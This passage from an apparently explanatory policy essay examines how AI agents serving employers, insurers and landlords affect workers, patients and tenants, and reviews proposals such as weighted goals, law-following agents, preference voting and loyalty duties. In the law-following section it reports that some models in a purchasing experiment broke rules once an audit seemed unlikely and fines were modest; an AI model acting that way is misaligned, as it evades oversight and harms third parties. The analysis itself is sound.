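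Shahidi and colleagues call the overall effect of AI agents on markets an empirical question. They warn of congestion and of sellers who make prices harder to compare, and they don't claim that agents will make markets fair or even efficient. Their argument works best for people who can choose among many sellers. A worker disputing her rota has one employer and a patient disputing a denial of coverage has one insurer, so their agents can't use a competitor's better offer as leverage.

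Agents might do more for groups. The 500 workers in the earlier example each preferred to let the others pay for a steady schedule. Their agents could sign a contract under which everyone pays $20 only if all 500 sign. A worker who refused would then lose a schedule worth $120 to her. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make such arrangements practical by making it easier to find out what people want and hold them to their promises. One stubborn worker could still block the deal, and the others would be tempted to go ahead without her, which would again give each worker a reason to let the others pay. The employer would also have to agree to negotiate.

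### Agent advocates and access to platforms

All this assumes that the agent works for the person using it. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect that most agents will not do so by default. Companies such as Google, Amazon and Meta already have the users, data and money, and an agent that knows everything about someone would be harder to leave than a website. The paper's alternative is an "agent advocate", which represents one person, as a lawyer does, whereas a platform profits from both sides it connects. The advocate could run on the user's own device or a private server, so that the platform learns less about the user.

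They ask for public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, for common technical standards, and for rules that stop platforms from shutting out rivals. The rules may matter soonest. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon, after Amazon alleged that the agent had entered its site without permission. LaMontagne compares a platform's own agent to rented bowling shoes, which are convenient but belong to the alley. Customers can't use their own agents instead if the platform can block them.

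Platforms have some good reasons to control access, such as preventing fraud and protecting other users' data. A platform's own agent may also work better because it can use features that outsiders can't. But when only the employer's chatbot can open the rota, a worker who wants to contest a shift has to rely on the agent of the employer she is disputing with. FairFare is also limited by what data it can get. It covers only Uber because the Lyft data that Argyle supplied didn't include passengers' fares.

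The vendor of an independent agent may have other customers. Nearly all the agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues run on models from three families, so a patient and her insurer could easily be paying the same model developer. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* proposes that agents doing the work of a lawyer or estate agent should carry the legal duties of one. These duties would help prevent hidden commissions and give the user someone to sue if her agent signed a bad lease. But a small non-profit might stop offering a tool that exposed it to such lawsuits, and a loyal agent could still negotiate badly.

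### When one agent is better than the other

Liu's simulated travel bookings, described earlier, give a rough idea of how much the choice of agent matters. The seller's agent swayed one of the two models acting for the traveller more than the other, but the gap was only six bookings out of 143, which could be due to chance. The travellers were also choosing whether to accept an offer, so the result doesn't show how two agents would divide the money in a negotiation.

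A tenant can benefit from an AI agent even if her landlord's agent is stronger. Suppose the landlord asks for $2,100 a month but would accept $1,900, and the tenant would pay the full $2,100 if she had to. Two equally good agents might settle on $2,000. If the landlord's agent is stronger and wins 70% of the $200 range, the rent is $2,040. The tenant then pays $480 a year more than she would with an equally good agent, but $720 less than if she hadn't negotiated.

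That saving may not last. If most tenants' agents talk the landlord down by $100, he can raise his asking rent by $100. Tenants with agents then pay what they paid before, and those without one pay $100 more. Both sides may also keep paying vendors for better agents that cancel each other out.

Even with the same model, workers, patients and tenants have a harder time instructing an agent than the organisations they deal with. Shahidi and colleagues point out that a home seller mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the local school. Similarly, an employer drawing up a rota can tell its agent to keep labour costs below a set figure. A worker has to explain that she can do late shifts except when her mother is ill, and that she would give up some pay for a fixed day off but not in December, which gives her agent more ways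 to misunderstand her.

### More appeals, more denials

If patients' agents write appeals and insurers' agents answer them, the number of appeals will rise. Whether wrong denials become less common depends on how much each appeal costs the insurer.

In Medicare's pilot, the review company earns about $120 for denying a $500 treatment, and loses that money if the denial is reversed. Suppose patients and doctors overturn 80% of the wrong denials they contest, and each dispute costs the company $150 in staff time, or $5 once software handles it.

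| | One in ten contested, staff reply | Six in ten contested, staff reply | Six in ten contested, software replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals per 100 wrong denials | 8 | 48 | 48 |
| Company's average gain per wrong denial | $95 | −$28 | $59 |

At first, the patients' tools get treatment for 40 more people and make wrong denials unprofitable. When the company automates its replies, those 40 people still get treatment, but wrong denials become profitable again. The company could then refuse more requests and leave the patients' agents to sort out which refusals were wrong, which would make everyone without an agent worse off than before.

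The 80% may not hold either. If independent reviewers have 500 hours a month for 1,000 appeals, they can spend half an hour on each. With 6,000 appeals, they would have five minutes for each. Reviewers would also find it harder to tell which patients had been wronged, because weak letters would look as polished as strong ones. This strengthens the case for a penalty on each reversal, which the company couldn't avoid by automating its replies.

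An agent appealing an insurer's decision has to work within the insurer's criteria, however good its appeal is. Suppose a plan covers an injection only after six weeks of physiotherapy. If a patient completed the six weeks but the insurer's records show four, an agent can prove the records wrong. If she stopped after four because the exercises made her worse, it can ask for an exception, but it can't change the requirement itself. Similarly, a driver's agent can pick the best of the trips on offer, but Uber still decides what each one pays.

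Pooled records are more useful for changing a rule, as the Colorado drivers found, because a legislature or court can see from them what happens to everybody. A company that handles thousands of appeals would have such records. If patients won nine in ten appeals against one criterion, a regulator would have good reason to review that criterion. But a vendor that charges for each appeal would lose those customers if the insurer fixed the rule, so patients may need someone else to publish the figures.

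## Proposals to represent third parties in an agent's objectives

A patient's own agent can dispute an insurer's decision, but it can't change the goal the insurer gave its system. Researchers, lawyers and legislators have proposed ways to make a buyer's agent take account of the people it affects. The boldest proposals would change the agent's goal. Others would forbid certain actions or give outsiders a vote. The mildest would keep the goal but make harming people more expensive for the buyer.

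### A weight on other people's losses

The most direct method is to include other people's losses in the agent's goal. In the earlier notation, a directly aligned agent maximises the buyer's payoff, *B*, and ignores everyone else's, *T*. A weighted agent maximises *B* + *wT*, where *w* = 0 gives direct alignment and *w* = 1 counts everyone equally.

For the employer with 500 workers, the fragmented schedule scores 100 − 80*w* and the steady one scores 90 − 20*w*. The steady schedule scores higher when *w* is more than one sixth, so an agent that counted a dollar of the workers' losses as 17 cents would choose it.

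Such a small weight is enough because the employer gains only 10 from fragmenting the shifts. If it gained 40, *w* would have to exceed two thirds. If it gained 70, even an agent that counted everyone equally would pick the fragmented schedule. The workers would still lose 60, because the weight only affects which schedule the agent picks and doesn't compensate them.

*T* is also hard to measure. An employer's records include hours and pay, but not missed school pickups or lost sleep. If the agent detects only half of the harm from each schedule, *w* has to exceed one third to change the agent's choice. If it counts only paid hours, and both schedules have the same number, the measured *T* is the same for both and no weight will change the choice. So a company could advertise a high weight without changing the rota.

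An employer that can choose *w*, the weight on workers' losses, has little reason to set it above zero. A developer could train a weight into its model, but nobody elected the developer to make that choice. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, describe the 2024 controversy over Google's attempt to make its Gemini image generator produce more diverse pictures. Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and critics accused AI companies of building their staff's politics into their products. A weight on workers' losses would be contentious too, since it affects how much employers give up for their workers. Setting the weight to zero is also a choice, and it favours whoever bought the system.

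A legislature has a better claim to make this decision, and it could do so without changing the software. If the law charged the employer 20 cents for every dollar of harm to workers, the fragmented schedule would be worth 100 − 16 = 84 to the employer and the steady one 90 − 4 = 86. An agent that maximized only the employer's profit would then pick the steady schedule, as it would if *w* were 0.2. Officials would still have to measure the harm, so real laws usually charge for something easier to count, such as a shift changed at short notice.

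### Agents that refuse to break the law

A fixed limit avoids the need to measure *T*. O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following" agents, which serve their principal loyally but refuse to break the law for her. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when doing so is to their advantage, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid a search. Some models in the purchasing experiment behaved like henchmen once they learned that an audit was unlikely and the fine was modest.

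*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes how a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues builds on agency law, the law on people who act for others. Human agents are answerable for their own offences. An employee who commits fraud for her boss can go to prison, so she has her own reason to refuse, and her boss can't so easily profit by harming outsiders. Software has no money or freedom to lose, so O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties on AI agents directly, without giving them rights, and require developers to design agents that fulfil those duties. In high-stakes settings, an organisation would have to show that its agent follows the law before using it.

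They think the case for requiring such agents is strongest in government, where legal immunity often protects officials who act unlawfully, and they are unsure when to require them elsewhere. They care most about criminal law, constitutional law and the basic rules on injuring others. These rules have a better mandate than a developer's values because elected legislatures passed many of them and courts can settle what they mean.

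The main weakness of having agents follow the law is that much of the harm workers, tenants and patients suffer is lawful. Both schedules would be legal in most American workplaces, so a law-following agent working for the employer would pick the fragmented one. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful when software takes them much faster or on a much larger scale. Splitting shifts became harmful in this way once software could do it with almost no effort.

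The law can also be unclear. No court has ruled on whether RealPage's software broke competition law, so a law-following agent asked to set rents the same way would have had to guess whether doing so was legal. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting agents take some legal risks. That seems sensible, since an agent that refused every doubtful request would be useless, but it could let the agent resolve each doubt in the principal's favour.

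Developers also can't guarantee that an agent will comply with the law. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current training methods often fail, and the European test described earlier suggests that showing a model the law isn't enough. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) still call law-following agents only a "plausibly desirable" technology.

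### Votes on food deliveries

An organisation can ask people what they want instead of estimating it. The best-documented attempt involved 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh that collects surplus food from shops and caterers. Its dispatchers match each donation to a food pantry, shelter or similar organisation, and volunteers drive it there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled over 100 donations. Dispatchers often picked recipients they had chosen recently, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations.

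For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year working with the people involved to build a program that matches donations with recipient organisations. Three staff members, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple taking part together) and six donors each trained a model of their own preferences. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in travel time, local poverty, number of clients, weeks since their last donation and a few other factors.

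The researchers used each participant's answers to estimate how much each factor mattered to that person. Each person's model scores a recipient by multiplying each factor by its estimated importance and adding the results. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 people who completed every session, ten chose the model trained on their answers and five chose the rules they had written.

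*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), by a team including some of the same researchers, reported that such models predicted choices with roughly 90% accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' later test on 50 new questions, the trained models matched between 56% and 94% of each person's answers. For the participant at 56%, hand-written rules matched 80%.

When a donation arrives, every model ranks all the eligible recipients. Under the Borda rule, a model ranking *m* recipients gives *m* − 1 points to its first choice, *m* − 2 to its second, and so on down to zero. The program adds up the points and shows the top 12 recipients to a dispatcher, who makes the final choice.

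Lee and colleagues tested the program on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018. The half of recipients that had received the fewest donations got about 5% of the total under the dispatchers and 20% under the program. On a scale where 0 means every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 means one gets them all, inequality fell from 68 to 42. The median trip also became slightly shorter, falling from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

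The more equal distribution isn't strong evidence for voting, because choosing recipients at random would have reduced inequality even further, to 32. The program also sent food to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% compared with 18.3% under the dispatchers. This is stronger evidence, because random choice would not have favoured those areas. But the deliveries were simulated, so no volunteer could decline a trip and no dispatcher could overrule the program.

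### Who gets a vote, and how many

All but one participant thought that some groups should have more say than others. On average they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Their reasons were sensible, since the staff run the whole service and donors have little to do with the food once it leaves them. But because three staff members shared 46% of the votes, each had as much influence as about five recipient organisations.

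These shares can decide the result. If the staff and donors all preferred a nearby pantry, and the recipients and volunteers all preferred a poorer one further away, the nearby pantry would win by 57 votes to 43. With one vote per participant, it would lose by 14 to 9. Choosing the shares is much like choosing *w*, and the same people tend to take part in both choices.

The people who eat the food had no vote, and pantry staff represented them in the research because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them and they usually knew nothing about how the food arrived. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of an algorithm used by a city government, similarly involved ombudsmen and civil-society groups because of their role in protecting citizens. Such representatives may understand the system better than most of the people they speak for, but an ombudsman hears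 mainly from people who complain. Staff at 412 Food Rescue had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models showed that many didn't, and one staff member realised she had mostly been hearing from those who did.

Participation also takes time. Eight of the original participants dropped out of later sessions because their schedules or jobs changed. An interpreter whose shifts change daily would find it especially hard to attend four sessions about her schedule. *The Right to AI* (2025) also warns that people tire of repeated consultations that produce no results.

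Training models to vote for people could reduce this burden, because people would only have to answer the questions once. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests combining votes from AI components that different people have contributed, perhaps in proportion to each contribution. That would suit a group of hospitals pooling their expertise, but would suit patients less well, because those who rarely see a doctor have little data to contribute. The researchers assembled and ran their test systems centrally, and stress that they did not put collective governance into practice.

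412 Food Rescue involved outsiders because its staff were unsure how to balance need against distance. An employer that only wants lower labour costs doesn't have that uncertainty, and would probably give others a vote only if a law or a union required it.

### Why people exaggerate

Language models already serve several principals, but their developers mostly settle conflicts between principals by ranking them. For example, an operator's instruction can override a user's. Treating principals more equally means asking each one what they want, which gives them a reason to misstate their preferences.

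Under the Borda rule, voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. For example, if five voters rank three pantries, each first place earns 2 points, each second place 1 and each last place none. Three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to A, and all rank C last, so A wins with 8 points to B's 7. If the two who favour B pretend that A is their last choice, A drops to 6 points and C rises from 0 to 2, so B wins with 7.

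Lee and colleagues think giving false answers is unlikely to work in their system, because each model votes on many unpredictable donations and one person can't foresee the effects. This is convincing for a particular delivery, but less so for the long run. A large pantry could claim to believe large pantries deserve priority, and gain on average without predicting anything. It wouldn't gain much with about three votes in 100, but an employer and a union that negotiate the same rota every week would have far more to gain from false answers.

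Asking for dollar amounts makes exaggeration even easier. If everyone reports honestly, an agent that picks the schedule with the highest total reported value will choose the steady one, because the workers gain $60,000 from it and the employer gains only $10,000 from the alternative. But the employer could change the outcome by claiming $70,000, and the workers could respond by claiming $600,000.

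The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a remedy from economics, charges each party for the loss it causes others by changing the result. If the employer claimed $70,000 and won, it would have to pay $60,000 for a schedule worth only $10,000 more to it, so it does better by telling the truth. If it tells the truth, the workers win, and no individual worker pays anything because the other 499 would have won without her.

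The remedy fails when people coordinate. Suppose the fragmented schedule were worth $100,000 more to the employer and should therefore win. If two workers each claimed they would lose a million dollars, they would still get the steady schedule, and neither would pay, because the other's claim alone would have secured it. A method that relies on colleagues not talking to each other is a poor fit for a workplace. Measuring interests in dollars also favours people who can afford to pay more for what they want.

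### Loyalty to the user

Much of the legal work on agents protects users whose agents secretly serve someone else, rather than third parties. In the Stanford University policy brief *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose applying the duty of loyalty that binds human agents to both the developer and the deployer, the company that offers the agent to users. They wouldn't apply it to the software, because software has no assets to pay damages.

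Their version has four parts. A company would have to disclose any commercial relationship that could influence its agent's choices. It could not let the agent steer users towards its own products or partners in ways that seriously harm the users' interests. It could use the data the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agreed to more. In certain high-stakes cases, such as some financial decisions, the agent would need the user's consent before acting.

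Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure alone wouldn't be enough, because a user can't judge a hotel recommendation without seeing the options that the agent rejected. Amazon's shopping agent, for instance, doesn't tell users how it weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. Courts probably won't impose the proposed duty without new legislation, since existing agency law requires the principal to control the agent directly. Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with sectors such as health care and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties.

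Congress has not passed a law of this kind. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which remains a discussion draft. Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, which would keep a list of those that met basic privacy and security standards. The draft would also bar agents from benefiting their provider "to the detriment of the user".

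An agent can meet that standard and still harm other people. In a city with 100 vacant apartments, each home-hunter's loyal agent might place refundable holds on five while its user decides. Twenty agents could tie up every apartment, and the twenty-first person would find nowhere to live, even though no agent took a secret commission or hid anything from its user. A duty of loyalty removes the influence of hidden sponsors but does not raise *w*.

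*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* shows why workers would find it hard to claim such a duty. The duty arises only if a party with power over someone's interests has also undertaken, openly or by implication, to act for that person's benefit. Employers generally haven't done so, though a companion app that presents itself as caring about its user may have.

Agency law protects some outsiders. Riedl and Desai point out that a person who deals with a human agent often needs to know who the principal is, to decide whether to do business and whom to hold responsible. They argue that developers have neglected this need. Genasci Smith and colleagues suggest digital credentials that would show whom an agent represents, who runs it and what it has permission to do. Without them, an agent that logs in with its user's password looks like the user. Credentials would help a landlord who receives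 an offer from a tenant's agent. They would be much less help to a worker whose problem is the rota her employer's agent made, because she already knows who her employer is.

### Conditions set by public buyers

A government can also influence an agent's goals when it buys one. Johnson and colleagues note that governments have long used their purchases to support minority-owned businesses and greener products. Five of the seven cities they studied could not build their own AI, so their main chance to shape it is when they buy it.

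A city that scores vendors on how they treat residents has to decide how much that criterion counts. If one vendor leads by eight points on price and features, a rival that treats residents better can't catch up when the criterion is worth five points out of 100, but it can when the criterion is worth 20. The officials who draw up the scoring sheet make this decision, and they have a better mandate than a developer because they answer to elected politicians.

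Such conditions are easy to avoid or withdraw. Cheap subscriptions can escape review, as the earlier account of city purchasing showed. The Biden administration set governance requirements for federal agencies' use of AI, and the Trump administration revoked them. The conditions also don't affect a private landlord or employer unless the vendor sells all its customers the version it built for the city.

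### Assessing harm and challenging it

An impact assessment makes an organisation describe the harm a system might do. It leaves *w* at zero but requires someone to think about *T*. Genasci Smith and colleagues object that American state laws and the EU's AI Act define the relevant risks and fields in advance, but an agent with access to many accounts can cause harm that nobody listed. An organisation that assesses its own system also has little reason to look hard for problems.

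Political support for such rules can fade quickly, as it did in Colorado. In 2024 the state passed the first comprehensive American state law on developing and using AI, separate from its law on drivers' pay. In May 2026, before the AI law took effect, the state repealed and replaced it. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, the new version narrows companies' obligations to transparency and limits consumers' rights over automated decisions. Telling a tenant that software helped to reject her application is much less useful if she can't do anything about it.

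A right to challenge a decision can change which option is best for the buyer without changing the agent's goal. The employer in the example gains $10,000 a year from the fragmented schedule. If that schedule led to 25 successful challenges a year, at $500 each in staff time and back pay, they would cost the employer $12,500, and the steady schedule would be the better choice. As with insurance appeals, this depends on people using the right, and on the employer not automating its replies so cheaply that challenges no longer affect its choice.

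Before people can challenge an agent's action, they have to find out that an agent was involved. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 public research papers, technical documents and other materials about agents. Forty clearly described the tools an agent could use, 37 clearly described records of what it did, and 30 clearly showed effects on third parties. Only one clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was about designing contestable AI in general, not a working agent. Only two clearly explained how to undo or repair an action's effects.

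These figures show what the materials described, not how often real systems lack such safeguards. A company may have a complaints process that its engineers never mention in a paper, though people outside the company can't use a process they have never heard of. The figures also rely mostly on one researcher's classifications, with no second person's results to compare.

A useful notice would tell an affected person what the agent did, who authorised it, which organisation is responsible and how to get a mistake corrected. But a log detailed enough to explain every change to a staff rota could also let managers watch workers more closely, so a worker may be better off with a short record of the decision that affected her.

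### Buyers who prefer obedience

Any restraint on an agent makes it less attractive to a buyer who gains from harming others. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own proposal. They describe each legal constraint as a tax on the principal's goals and expect healthy demand for henchmen if vendors can sell them.

Most agents run on a few model families, so restraints built into those models could affect many buyers at once. But the models differ enough that a buyer can choose one with weaker restraints. Riedl and Desai note that a determined user can also run a model that has not been through safety training. This takes hardware and skill, which a large employer has.

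A voluntary restraint is therefore most likely to last where the buyer gives up little by accepting it or where customers value it. A rule that applies to every buyer is more durable because buyers can't avoid it by switching vendors. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest technical measures that would keep AI henchmen off large-scale computing systems. These measures might stop a criminal gang but wouldn't affect an employer whose agent does nothing illegal.

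### What organisations have tried

Most of this work is still theoretical. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers on governing AI agents and listed only one as empirical. Nearly all the others set out concepts, legal arguments or technical proposals. The review found only one formal framework for governing agents, which Singapore released in January 2026.

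| Proposal | Tried in use | Still on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted goal | Developers' general instructions to consider other people | A stated weight and an agreed measure of harm |
| Law-following agent | Developers' instructions to obey the law | Legal duties on agents, and proof of compliance before use |
| Voting by preference models | A working program, tested on past food donations | Votes for workers, tenants or patients |
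| Duty of loyalty | Long-standing law for human agents | The AI AGENT Act and the Stanford proposal |
| Conditions set by public buyers | New questions and contract terms in some American cities | Evidence that they change what vendors build |
| Right to challenge | Insurance appeals, and rules for app workers in a few EU countries | A route from an agent's action to a remedy for outsiders |

An employer could test a weighted goal as cheaply as Lee and colleagues tested their votes, by running last year's demand through its scheduling software with *w* set at 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 and showing the resulting rotas to the people who would have worked them. Before anyone's shifts changed, the workers could point out harms that the software had not counted, and the employer would learn what each weight would have cost.
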